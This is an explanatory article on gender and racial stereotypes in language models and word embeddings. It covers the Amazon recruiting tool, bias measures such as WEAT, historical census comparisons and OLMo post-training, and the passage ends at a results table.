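# Gender and racial stereotypes in language models, and the mistake of treating algorithmic outputs as objective

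## What is a stereotype in a language model, and why does objectivity come into it?

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text to predict the next word, which lets them write, answer questions, and summarise or rate what people have written. The text they learn from contains stereotypes about women, men and racial groups, and researchers have found many of the same stereotypes in what the programs write and in how they rate people. Other researchers, mostly in psychology and law, study whether people assume a computed score is neutral, and whether that assumption makes the score harder to contest. Both subjects are relevant to a recruiting tool that Amazon built and abandoned in the 2010s, before today's chatbots.

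### The Amazon recruiting tool

*Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on five anonymous sources who knew the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon's engineering hub in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, worked on programs to find promising job candidates. The team made 500 models, each for a specific job function and location, and trained each one to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The training data was ten years of résumés sent to the company, mostly by men. The programs gave each applicant a score from one to five stars. One source said the aim was to feed in 100 résumés, get the top five back and hire those people.

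By 2015 Amazon had realised that its scores for software developers and other technical posts were not neutral between men and women. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two all-women's colleges. Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but they could still sort candidates by some other stand-in for sex. Some verbs were such stand-ins. The models favoured words such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés, and gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as writing computer code.

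Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources said the tool's problems went beyond gender bias. It often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. Retellings usually give the gender bias as the reason the project ended. *Algorithmic discrimination*, a 2024 article on US legal practice, says the company scrapped the project because it could not fix the bias.

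It is unclear how the tool affected actual applicants. According to Dastin's sources, recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin does not say how large the penalty was, or how many women, if any, lost an interview because of it.

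The Amazon models are now old and technically outdated. They weighed the terms in a résumé and could not write a sentence, so their failings are poor evidence of how a current language model would rate the same résumé. The use of software in hiring has since spread. *Bias in AI systems*, an article from January 2026, describes recruitment tools that screen applications, schedule interviews, analyse candidates' expressions and predict how well they will perform.

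### Association, stereotype, bias, discrimination

At least four different things went wrong in the Amazon case, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. Most accounts call them all "bias" without distinguishing between them.

A statistical association can be found by counting. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 old résumés, 100 of which led to a hire. Forty of the 1,000 contain the word "women's", and 2 of those 40 led to a hire. The hiring rate is then 5% with the word and about 10% without it. A program trained only to predict past hiring will match the record slightly better if it lowers the score of résumés containing "women's". The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show why the rate was lower. Recruiters may have been prejudiced, or the difference may be due to chance, since only 40 résumés contain the word. The training procedure also has no general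 way to separate patterns the employer would happily use, such as years of experience, from patterns the employer would be ashamed to use.

A stereotype is a widely shared generalisation that links a social group to a trait, role or occupation. An association that exists only in a spreadsheet nobody has read is not a stereotype, because people don't share it. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) defines stereotyping more tightly, as a type of statement that treats the members of a group as similar to one another and different from outsiders, and makes a trait a sign of really belonging to the group. Under this definition, the content can be neutral or even flattering, as with the "model minority" image of Asian Americans. A model that describes every woman as warm and caring is therefore stereotyping too.

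The penalty on the word "women's" matches the familiar stereotype that engineering is men's work. The reward for "executed" is harder to connect to a stereotype, though it could still keep women from getting jobs. One could link it to the idea that men are assertive, but hardly anyone holds a belief about who writes "executed" on a résumé.

In statistics, a biased estimate is one that is off in a consistent direction. In the study of stereotypes, bias means that a program's output differs systematically by a person's group when the task gives no reason for it to. If two résumés for a software job differ only in that one applicant captained the chess club and the other the women's chess club, and the program gives the second fewer stars, that is bias, because the difference has no bearing on writing software. The definition is hard to apply because someone has to decide which differences the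 task gives reason for, and measurement can't settle that.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language-processing systems. It argues that calling a system's behaviour biased is a value judgment, and that many of the papers never explained who is harmed or why. The papers used the phrase "racial bias" for quite different findings. One was that in word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), names associated with African Americans lay closer to unpleasant words than names associated with European Americans did. Another was that programs rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The first finding is about how a system represents the people in a text and the second is about how it treats the people who write one, so a remedy for either might not help with the other.

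A biased output may or may not be unlawful discrimination. *Algorithmic discrimination at work* (Kelly-Lyth, 2023) explains the rules in EU employment law. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race, and an employer can almost never justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is a suitable and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Similarly, *Algorithmic discrimination* notes that under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for the unequal impact of a practice that seems neutral.

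The reach of that defence is disputed, as one of Kelly-Lyth's examples shows. An employer trains a model on past successful applications. The model gives higher scores for slow speech, active verbs and certain sports, which are all more common among male applicants. People with high scores go on to get good reviews and quick promotions, so the employer calls the score accurate. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, whom Kelly-Lyth discusses, thinks an employer with an accurate model will probably be able to argue that nothing else works as well. She answers that the reviews and promotions came from managers who may favour men. The score would then be good at predicting unequal outcomes in an unequal company, and a court need not accept that as accuracy.

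In a talk abstract on the UT Austin School of Information's page *Reuben Binns*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue that certain kinds of algorithmic bias are direct discrimination, which an employer could not defend as proportionate. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) proposes tests for identifying such cases, based on whether a feature can stand in for a protected trait and whether the system uses it that way. The names of two all-women's colleges look like strong candidates, but "executed" looks like a weak one because plenty of women write it.

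### Harm to a group's image, harm to a person's chances

Researchers also distinguish between types of harm. In the definitions Blodgett and colleagues use, allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between social groups. For example, a woman suffers allocational harm when her two-star score keeps her off an interview list. Representational harm arises when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Corvi and colleagues take an example from a collection of machine-generated text, "Gay men are not very masculine", which portrays a group unfavourably without taking a job from anyone.

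The harm in such a case is harder to identify than it is with the interview list. Corvi and colleagues separate the system's behaviour, which is the sentence, from its effects in the world. They hold that the sentence reinforces a social hierarchy as soon as the system produces it, and that it may also, then or later, change what readers believe or how they feel. An experiment could measure the effect on readers, but whether the sentence reinforces a hierarchy is closer to a matter of definition. A sceptic could accept that the sentence is a stereotype and still doubt that repeating it once more has any effect.

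Representational and allocational harm can be linked, but the link needs its own evidence. Of the 146 papers surveyed by Blodgett and colleagues, 30 gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Others pointed to stereotypes in a system and speculated about the effects on résumé screening without testing for them. Blodgett and colleagues argue that representational harm is worth studying in its own right, even when it does not affect a hiring decision. Research on stereotypes therefore does not need to be justified by job losses that nobody has measured.

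More recent work usually adds quality-of-service harm, where a system performs worse for some groups of users than for others. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such gaps can contribute to both of the older categories.

### How text becomes a model

A training corpus is the collection of text from which a system learns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes the general method, deep learning, in which a model learns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. When the model makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. For a language model, an example is a stretch of text and the task is to predict what comes next. After "the engineer picked up", the model assigns a probability to "his", "her",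 "the" and every other possible continuation.

Developers train a language model in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data along with the models. The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from the corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), from sources that included web pages and academic papers. No group of people could read that much, so even when a corpus is public, researchers have to sample it to estimate what it contains about women or about Black people.

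After this training, the model is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For Olmo 3, post-training used example answers to imitate, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For the larger Olmo 3 model, building the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. Developers have most of their influence over how an assistant answers during post-training, after the model has already learned the patterns of the corpus.

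### Two claims, and why objectivity matters

Critics of language models tend to argue that the models absorb stereotypes from their training text and reproduce them when writing or assessing people. The Amazon tool makes this plausible but doesn't establish it, since it was a different sort of program. The same critics also tend to argue that a machine's results look objective, which makes them harder to dispute. "Objective" here has its everyday meaning of relying on facts rather than anybody's opinion.

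*Examining potential gender bias in automated-job alerts in the Spanish market*, a 2021 study, describes a tendency to believe that machines are more objective and rational than humans, and free of biases. Dastin wrote that employers had long wanted technology that would make them less dependent on recruiters' subjective opinions. The hope for more objective hiring is reasonable, because human recruiters can be biased. In a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers responded 50% more often to résumés with white-sounding names than to equivalent ones with Black-sounding names. Kelly-Lyth accepts that an algorithm may be less biased than the people it replaces. The mistake is to assume, without making that comparison, that a result is neutral because a machine computed it.

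The evidence is mixed on whether people actually make that mistake and whether it stops them from objecting. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based an experiment on the Amazon case. They told 240 Americans about a technology company whose first round of screening gave women systematically fewer stars than men. Half read that an algorithm had assigned the stars, and half that a personnel specialist had. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the algorithm's objectivity at 51 and the specialist's at 25, for identical conduct. They also saw the algorithm as less prejudiced, and in a follow-up study its discrimination caused less outrage.

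That is a large gap, but 51 is only the middle of the scale. Participants still rated the algorithm's conduct as discriminatory, at 80 compared with 89 for the human. The objectivity score averaged their agreement with three statements: that the decision-maker is data-driven, relies on facts and is unaffected by personal opinions. A person could agree with all three about Amazon's tool and still think its scores unfair. Participants also knew from the story that women had received lower scores, which a rejected applicant seldom knows.

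Other research points the other way, including some that Bigman and colleagues cite. People are reluctant to let machines make important medical, legal and military decisions, and they tend to see personnel decisions made by algorithms as unfair. Someone who already distrusts the machine has no reason to defer to its score.

A score can also be hard to dispute for reasons unrelated to how objective it looks. Critics of automated hiring acknowledged to Dastin that suing an employer over it could be extremely difficult, because candidates might never know that the employer had used it. Their not knowing protects the decision whether or not people trust algorithms. For people with access to it, though, software can be easier to question than a person. Kelly-Lyth points out that automation can make discriminatory criteria more traceable. Amazon's engineers, who had access to the programs when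 applicants did not, found a penalty attached to a single word and edited it out, which nobody can do with a recruiter's hunch.

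## How does a system learn stereotypes from text?

In the 2010s, researchers studied word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, and showed how a program can pick up stereotypes from text. Embeddings are older and much simpler than chatbots. Each word has one fixed list, so anyone can look up "nurse" and measure how close it is to "she". A current language model also turns words into numbers, but it works out new ones for each passage, which makes them harder to inspect. Findings about embeddings are therefore weak evidence of how a current assistant behaves, but they do explain how a program can learn a stereotype that nobody wrote into it.

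### Words as lists of numbers

Mathematicians call a list of numbers a vector, and you can draw a short one as an arrow. Real embeddings often use about 300 numbers per word, but two are enough for an invented example:

- he = (0.8, 0.6)
- she = (−0.8, 0.6)
- nurse = (−0.6, 0.8)

The usual measure of similarity between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. All three arrows here have length 1, so you can calculate the cosine for any two by multiplying their first numbers together, multiplying their second numbers together, and adding the results. For "nurse" and "she" this gives (−0.6 × −0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. For "nurse" and "he" it gives (−0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.6) = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. This example is exaggerated. In a real embedding, "nurse" is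 fairly close to both men's and women's words, since all of them refer to people, and the bias is the difference between the two distances.

A training procedure, rather than a programmer, works out these numbers from the words that occur nearby, on the theory that a word's meaning is how people use it. Bryson (2016), a computer scientist who worked on one of the main studies, argues in a blog post that prejudice then becomes part of a word's meaning.

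One widely used procedure, GloVe, has two steps, which Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, set out. First, it goes through the corpus and counts how often each word occurs near each other word. This produces an enormous table, with a row for every word and a column for every possible neighbour. Then it adjusts the vectors, step by step, until they reproduce the table as well as they can. If $X_{ij}$ is the count for word $i$ and neighbour $j$, GloVe makes this sum as small as possible:

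$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\left(w_i \cdot u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector for word $i$, and $u_j$ is a second vector for word $j$ in its role as a neighbour. The product $w_i \cdot u_j$ is the same multiply-and-add sum as in the example. The numbers $b_i$ and $c_j$ adjust for some words being common everywhere, and $f$ gives more weight to pairs that often occur together. The squared bracket is the error for one pair.

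If two words have the same neighbours in the same proportions, roughly the same vector fits both of their rows, so the procedure puts the words close together. The other popular procedure, word2vec, gets a similar result without building the table. It trains a small neural network to guess a word from its neighbours, or the neighbours from the word, and uses numbers from inside the network as the vectors.

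Suppose a corpus contains many sentences in which a nurse finishes her shift or phones her husband. "Nurse" then appears near many of the same words as "she", so the two vectors end up close even if no sentence states that nurses are women.

### Why counting pairs of words misleads

Counting how often "nurse" occurs next to "male" and next to "female" fails to capture the word's gender association, as Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues explain in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", and "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback". By these counts, nurses would be more male than quarterbacks, but only about 13% of US nurses are men, according to labour statistics in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026).

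The usual explanation is reporting bias. People mention what is unusual and leave out what they expect readers to assume, so text overrepresents rare events and underrepresents ordinary ones, as *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) notes. For example, a writer who expects readers to picture a woman doesn't need to write "female nurse".

This explanation may not fully apply to jobs. People rarely call a banana yellow but do point out a blue one. If the same held for jobs, writers would mention gender more often when discussing jobs that one gender dominates, to point out the exceptions. *Are Female Carpenters like Blue Bananas?* (Ju, Ulrich and Williams, 2024) tested this on 37 occupations in two large collections of text, and found a correlation close to zero in both (0.13 on Reddit and −0.12 on Wikipedia). On Reddit, writers mentioned gender more often for jobs with more women.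 This was true of "male" (a correlation of 0.42) as well as "female" (0.50). Ju and colleagues suggest that gender comes up more in these jobs because people see women's jobs as more gendered. Some of the "male nurse" effect may therefore have little to do with surprise. Under either explanation, how often writers mention gender is a poor guide to who does the job.

Counting which words occur together can also mislead. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of school books from 34 countries, points out that "he went to the doctor" counts as a male word occurring with "doctor", although the sentence doesn't indicate the doctor's gender.

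Comparing all of a word's neighbours can get round the problem. In this invented table, each number is how often the word on the left occurs near the word at the top:

| | male | female | husband | wife | pregnant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| she | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| he | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

If you treat each word's row in the table as a vector, "nurse" is much closer to "she" (cosine 0.96) than to "he" (0.48). "Nurse" occurs three times as often with "male" as with "female", which on its own would misleadingly suggest that nurses are men, but the "husband", "wife" and "pregnant" columns outweigh this. An embedding works in a similar way, but compresses a far larger table into a few hundred numbers per word.

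Bolukbasi and colleagues claim only that embeddings may avoid reporting bias in some cases, and they note that the method needs a lot of text. The method can't recover information that writers never hint at. For visual facts, such as the colours of objects, *Event knowledge in large language models* cites studies in which models trained on text and other data, such as images, did better than models trained on text alone.

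### The Google News embedding

A word2vec embedding of Google News articles made the subject famous. It represented each of 3 million words and phrases with 300 numbers. Bolukbasi and colleagues remark that one might have expected little gender bias in it, since professional journalists wrote many of the articles.

They first subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", which gives an arrow pointing from "he" to "she". In the toy example, this arrow is (−1.6, 0), or (−1, 0) after shrinking it to length 1, and "nurse" scores 0.6 along it. They scored occupations in the real embedding the same way. The six closest to the "she" end were homemaker, nurse, receptionist, librarian, socialite and hairdresser. The six closest to the "he" end were maestro, skipper, protege, philosopher, captain and architect.

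To test whether these scores matched human stereotypes, Bolukbasi and colleagues had ten US crowd workers rate each occupation as stereotypically female, male or neutral. The ratings and scores had a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean the same order. They call this strong, but moderate seems fairer. A GloVe embedding of web pages ordered the occupations similarly to the Google News one, with a correlation of 0.81, so the pattern is not peculiar to word2vec or to news.

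A single word pair such as "he" and "she" is unreliable for measuring gender because gendered words can have other meanings. "Man" can be an exclamation or a verb, and regulations can "grandfather" people in. The researchers therefore took the differences for ten pairs, including "her"/"his" and "daughter"/"son", and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation among them. They called this the gender direction, $g$, and used it to define two kinds of bias.

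Direct bias is the average size of the cosine between $g$ and a set of words that should be neutral, ignoring whether each word leans male or female:

$$\text{DirectBias} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|$$

Here $N$ is the set of neutral words. For 327 occupations, the direct bias was 0.08. That is hard to interpret, since a cosine of 0.08 is an angle of about 85 degrees, nearly a right angle. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of different sizes on the same sample of Wikipedia and found that direct bias shrank as the number of dimensions grew. The number of dimensions often mattered more than the choice of text. They don't think larger embeddings are fairer, because the cosine between any two randomly chosen words shrinks too, so the fall is probably just geometry. The order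 of the occupations changed much less, at least from 128 dimensions up, so the claim that "nurse" leans further towards "she" than "captain" does is more trustworthy than the figure of 0.08.

Indirect bias is a link between two gender-neutral words that comes from gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues drew a line from the word vector for "softball" to the one for "football" and looked for the occupations at each end. Near "softball" they found "pitcher", a position in the sport, but also "bookkeeper", "receptionist", "registered nurse" and "waitress". They then removed the gender direction from the vectors and measured how much of each occupation's similarity to "softball" disappeared. It was 67% for "receptionist" and about zero for "pitcher". Neutral words can therefore stand in for gender, as they could in Amazon's recruiting tool.

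They looked at race more briefly. On a line from "minorities" to "whites", the occupations closest to "whites" included parliamentarian, legislator and lawyer, and those closest to "minorities" were butler, footballer, socialite and crooner. They didn't have crowd workers check these associations.

Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine two students at Carnegie Mellon whose web pages differ only in the names John and Mary. The embedding places computing terms closer to male names, so a search engine that used it to look for a computer science student would rank John's page higher. If an employer were searching, this would be allocational harm. Bolukbasi and colleagues did not test a real search engine.

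### What is wrong with the famous analogies

This research is best known for the analogy in the paper's title, "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". Embeddings had become popular partly because they could solve analogies by arithmetic. To complete "man is to king as woman is to x", you take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and look for the nearest word, which is "queen". The same arithmetic produced "homemaker" in the title's analogy.

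Bolukbasi and colleagues also wrote a program that produced pairs of words to match "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half the workers considered 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and thought 29 reflected a gender stereotype, such as "nurse" and "surgeon". The researchers used the share of stereotyped pairs to show that their method for removing bias worked.

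The standard analogy software never returns a word from the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) point out in *Fair is Better than Sensational* that it therefore could not answer "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", however fair the embedding might be. When they lifted the restriction, the standard method completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with "doctor" instead of "nurse". The answer to the computer programmer analogy changed from "homemaker" to "computer programmer".

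Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the restriction in an appendix. The nearest word to the result is very often the word you started from, because the step from "man" to "woman" is short compared with the distance between most words. If the restriction is partly responsible for "homemaker", it is also partly responsible for the answers that make the method look good, such as "queen". Without it, accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%, and "man is to king as woman is to x" gave "king" instead of "queen".

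The pair-finding program has a similar flaw. It gives a word paired with itself a score of zero, so "she is to doctor as he is to doctor" can never appear in the list. Its results also depend on arbitrary settings. Nissim and colleagues searched for the partner of "doctor" while varying the size of the vocabulary and the limit on how far apart the two words could be. The results included "doctors", "nurse", "midwife", "gynecologist" and "woman". Some of these aren't clear examples of a stereotype. For instance, "gynecologist" is a reasonable result of combining "doctor" and "woman", because a gynecologist is a doctor whose patients are women.

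People also tend to find the bias they are looking for. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed the question, so their actual result was "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They still found examples that looked like bias against Black people because they chose from a list of top answers.

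The analogies are therefore poor evidence, and the crowd's count of 29 out of 150 is hard to interpret. But the ranking of occupations and the link between "receptionist" and "softball" don't use analogies. Both compare words with a direction, and no rule forces the answer to be different for men and women. Nissim and colleagues agree that embeddings contain human biases and cite other measurements as better evidence.

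### The Word Embedding Association Test

The best known of those measurements is the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) published in *Science* in the paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. An earlier draft (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) gives the method and results in full.

They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words as fast as they can. Most people are faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are reversed. Psychologists take the difference in speed as a sign of how strongly people link the ideas. An embedding has no reaction times, so the researchers used the cosines between word vectors instead.

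The test needs four lists of words. Two are targets, such as science words ($X$) and arts words ($Y$), and two are attributes, such as male words ($A$) and female words ($B$). Each target word $w$ gets a score for how much closer it is to the male words than to the female ones:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the average scores of the two target lists and divides the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out all the scores are:

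$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x \in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std-dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

In the toy example, "nurse" scores 0 − 0.96 = −0.96. If "engineer" is (0.6, 0.8), it scores 0.96 − 0 = 0.96. The difference is 1.92, the standard deviation of the two scores is 0.96, and the effect size is 2, the maximum. It would also be 2 if the scores were 0.01 and −0.01. A large effect size therefore means the test separates the two lists cleanly, but their scores may differ very little.

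To check that a result wasn't luck, the researchers pooled the target words and considered every way to split them into two equal lists. If very few splits give a bigger difference than the original split, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues used an existing GloVe embedding, trained on about 840 billion words of web text, and took their word lists from published psychology experiments. This left them much less room to pick words that would produce a striking result. The table shows the effect sizes from the original experiments and from the embedding.

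| Association | People | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American names with unpleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Male words with mathematics, female words with arts | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Male words with science, female words with arts | 1.47 | 1.24 |

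The direction is the same in every row of the table. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn against comparing the figures for people with those for the embedding, because the former depend on how individuals differ from each other and the latter on how words differ. The table therefore doesn't show that the embedding is more sexist than people about careers.

They also used names from the 2004 résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which employers responded more often to white-sounding names. The white-sounding names were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50 or 1.28, depending on the list of pleasant words. This is suggestive, but connecting it to hiring requires assuming that a name's closeness to words like "joy" stands in for an interview invitation. The result shows that the web text contained an association that fits the employers' behaviour, but it can't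 show that employers got their prejudice from text.

Some of the associations accurately described the workforce. For 50 occupations, the researchers measured how much closer each word was to female words than to male words, and compared this with the percentage of women in the job according to US labour statistics for 2015. The correlation was 0.90. They did the same for first names that both men and women have, such as Kelly and Jesse, and got a correlation of 0.84 with census figures from 1990. Nobody had given the program either set of statistics. The researchers had to drop occupations they could not reduce to a single word, so the 50 aren't a random sample of jobs.

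These results hardly depend on the choice of embedding. The tests also gave large effects on the Google News embedding, and the two embeddings' gender scores for occupations had a correlation of 0.88. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues cite pilot work in which simply counting how often words occur together gave substantially weaker results, as one would expect if such counts are misleading. A later study, *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, applied the three gender tests to 82 language editions of Wikipedia and to web text in 75 languages. It found stronger stereotypes in the languages of richer and more individualistic countries.

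### A century of census data

A correlation of 0.90 with labour statistics could mean that embeddings contain little besides facts about who does which job. To examine this, *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) offers a separate embedding of American books and other texts for each decade from 1910 to 1990, and uses the Google News embedding for recent times. For each occupation, the researchers calculated the difference between its distance to women's words and its distance to men's words, then compared these differences with census records.

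As women entered more of the occupations between the 1950s and the 1990s, the occupation words moved closer, on average, to women's words. The match was looser for single occupations. In the Google News embedding, the share of women in a job in 2015 accounted for about 50% of the variation in the scores. (The correlation of 0.90 that Caliskan and her co-authors found would be about 81% on this scale.) In the embeddings for separate decades, the share of women accounted for much less, as little as 12% in one decade. In each of those decades, even the words for jobs with equal numbers of men and women were closer to men's words, so the historical texts contained a tilt towards men that was absent from the census.

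Garg and colleagues then compared the Google News scores with the crowd's stereotype ratings that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the scores, against 45% for the census figures on the same jobs. Jobs that seemed more feminine to the crowd than expected from their workforce also tended to be closer to women's words than expected (a correlation of 0.81). In an earlier draft, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) put the ratings and the census figures into one statistical model, and only the ratings still helped to predict the scores.

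The embedding therefore fits people's stereotypes better than it fits the workforce, at least for these jobs and these raters, who may not be typical Americans. This means its associations don't merely reflect the facts of employment. Whether a perfect match with those facts would make an output fair is a separate question.

The adjectives closest to women's words also changed, from ones such as "charming", "placid" and "delicate" in 1910 to ones such as "maternal", "caring" and "emotional" in 1990. The biggest change from one decade to the next came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. Words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", slowly became more associated with women after 1960, at a rate that would have made them gender-neutral soon after 2020. Associations with words for physical appearance did not change significantly. Garg and colleagues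 warn against relying on single words, because embeddings are noisy. "Hysterical", for example, fell from the top five words for women in 1920 to outside the top 100 in 1990, but in the Google News embedding it is more strongly linked to women than "emotional" is.

The researchers used surnames to represent ethnic groups. The adjectives closest to 20 Asian surnames, most of them Chinese, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel" in 1910, and "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive" in 1990. The researchers checked their scores for how close each adjective was to the surnames against surveys of Princeton students about Chinese people from 1933, 1951 and 1969. The survey answers accounted for only 15% of the variation in the scores, but changes in the answers between 1933 and 1969 accounted for 47% of the changes in the scores. For Asian Americans' jobs, the match with the census was very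 weak, at about 7%. The study leaves out Black Americans because they share too many surnames with white Americans for the method to tell the two groups apart. The evidence on anti-Black associations in embeddings comes mainly from first names.

### Tracing a bias to particular articles

If the associations come from the corpus, it should be possible to find the documents responsible. One could delete an article, retrain the embedding and see whether the measured bias changes, but repeating this for every article would take far too long. Removing an article slightly changes the counts in GloVe's table, and Brunet and colleagues derived a formula that estimates, without retraining, how far each relevant word's vector would move as a result.

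They applied it to 20 years of *New York Times* articles, measuring bias with the Word Embedding Association Test for science, arts and gender. The embedding trained on these articles had an effect size of 1.14. Most articles made almost no difference to the bias. But when they deleted the 1,000 articles that contributed most to it (0.07% of the total) and trained the embedding again, the effect reversed, and science words were closer to female words. Deleting articles at random had no significant effect. The method's estimates matched the results of retraining almost perfectly.

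The articles that increased the bias were mostly about male scientists and engineers. They included obituaries of men with scientific careers and a list of 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. One article that reduced the bias was about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy. An article can increase the bias without containing a sexist sentence, because even an accurate and respectful obituary of a male astronomer can move "astronomy" a little closer to "he".

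Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words. They used synonyms, which affected the test words through shared neighbours. The same process puts "nurse" near "she", and it makes the source of a bias hard to find by searching for suspicious phrases. In a smaller experiment with Simple English Wikipedia, Brunet and colleagues reduced the effect size by 40% by deleting ten articles chosen with their method. Deleting ten chosen with a method based on counts reduced it by 4%.

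Part of this result is due to a weakness in the test, so it does not show that stereotypes come from a few bad documents that a developer could throw away. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's position in the embedding depends on few neighbouring words, so a handful of articles can move it a long way, but the test gives it as much weight as a common word. Brunet and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this to make an embedding look fairer than it is. The tests on names may have a similar problem, since Caliskan and her co-authors had to drop several African American names that were too rare in their corpus.

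The reduction occurred in word2vec as well as GloVe. Deleting the 10,000 most influential articles, less than 1% of the newspaper, cut the effect size in a word2vec embedding from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant loss of accuracy on ordinary analogies. This bears on the claim by Caliskan and her co-authors, in the title of their 2016 draft, that embeddings from human language "necessarily contain human biases". The published title leaves out "necessarily". A developer can apparently remove most of one measured bias by choosing the text carefully, but has to know which bias to look for. Brunet and colleagues chose their articles to change the result of a single test.

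## Does training a model into a chatbot remove the stereotypes?

Training a base model into a chatbot can change its stereotypes a great deal without removing them, at least in the models whose training researchers have been able to follow. To do this, researchers need the training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at each stage. Commercial developers rarely release either. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its OLMo models, which is why much of the evidence comes from them. The OLMo models in these studies are small by current standards, so the effects may differ in size in the leading assistants.

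### From the Dolma corpus to OLMo 7B

OLMo 7B, an early seven-billion-weight model in the family, was trained on Dolma, a corpus of about three trillion tokens. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) listed 220 occupations and retrieved a sample of 100,000 Dolma documents for each. They searched these for sentences that paired the occupation with gendered words such as "she" or "husband". Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at about 85%. For most occupations, women's share in the text was lower than their share of the US workforce, which matches the tilt towards men that Garg and colleagues found in historical texts.

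They compared the corpus with the writing of three versions of the model: the base model; SFT (for supervised fine-tuning), which had further training on example answers; and Instruct, which had the same training as SFT plus training on pairs of better and worse answers. The three versions produced over 3 million texts about people in the 220 occupations, and the researchers counted only texts whose gendered words all indicated the same gender. The table shows how many percentage points women's share of the counted texts was above or below their share in Dolma.

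| Occupations | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Computing and mathematics | −5.7 | +18.5 | +46.6 |
| Administrative support | −3.0 | +16.3 | +37.5 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
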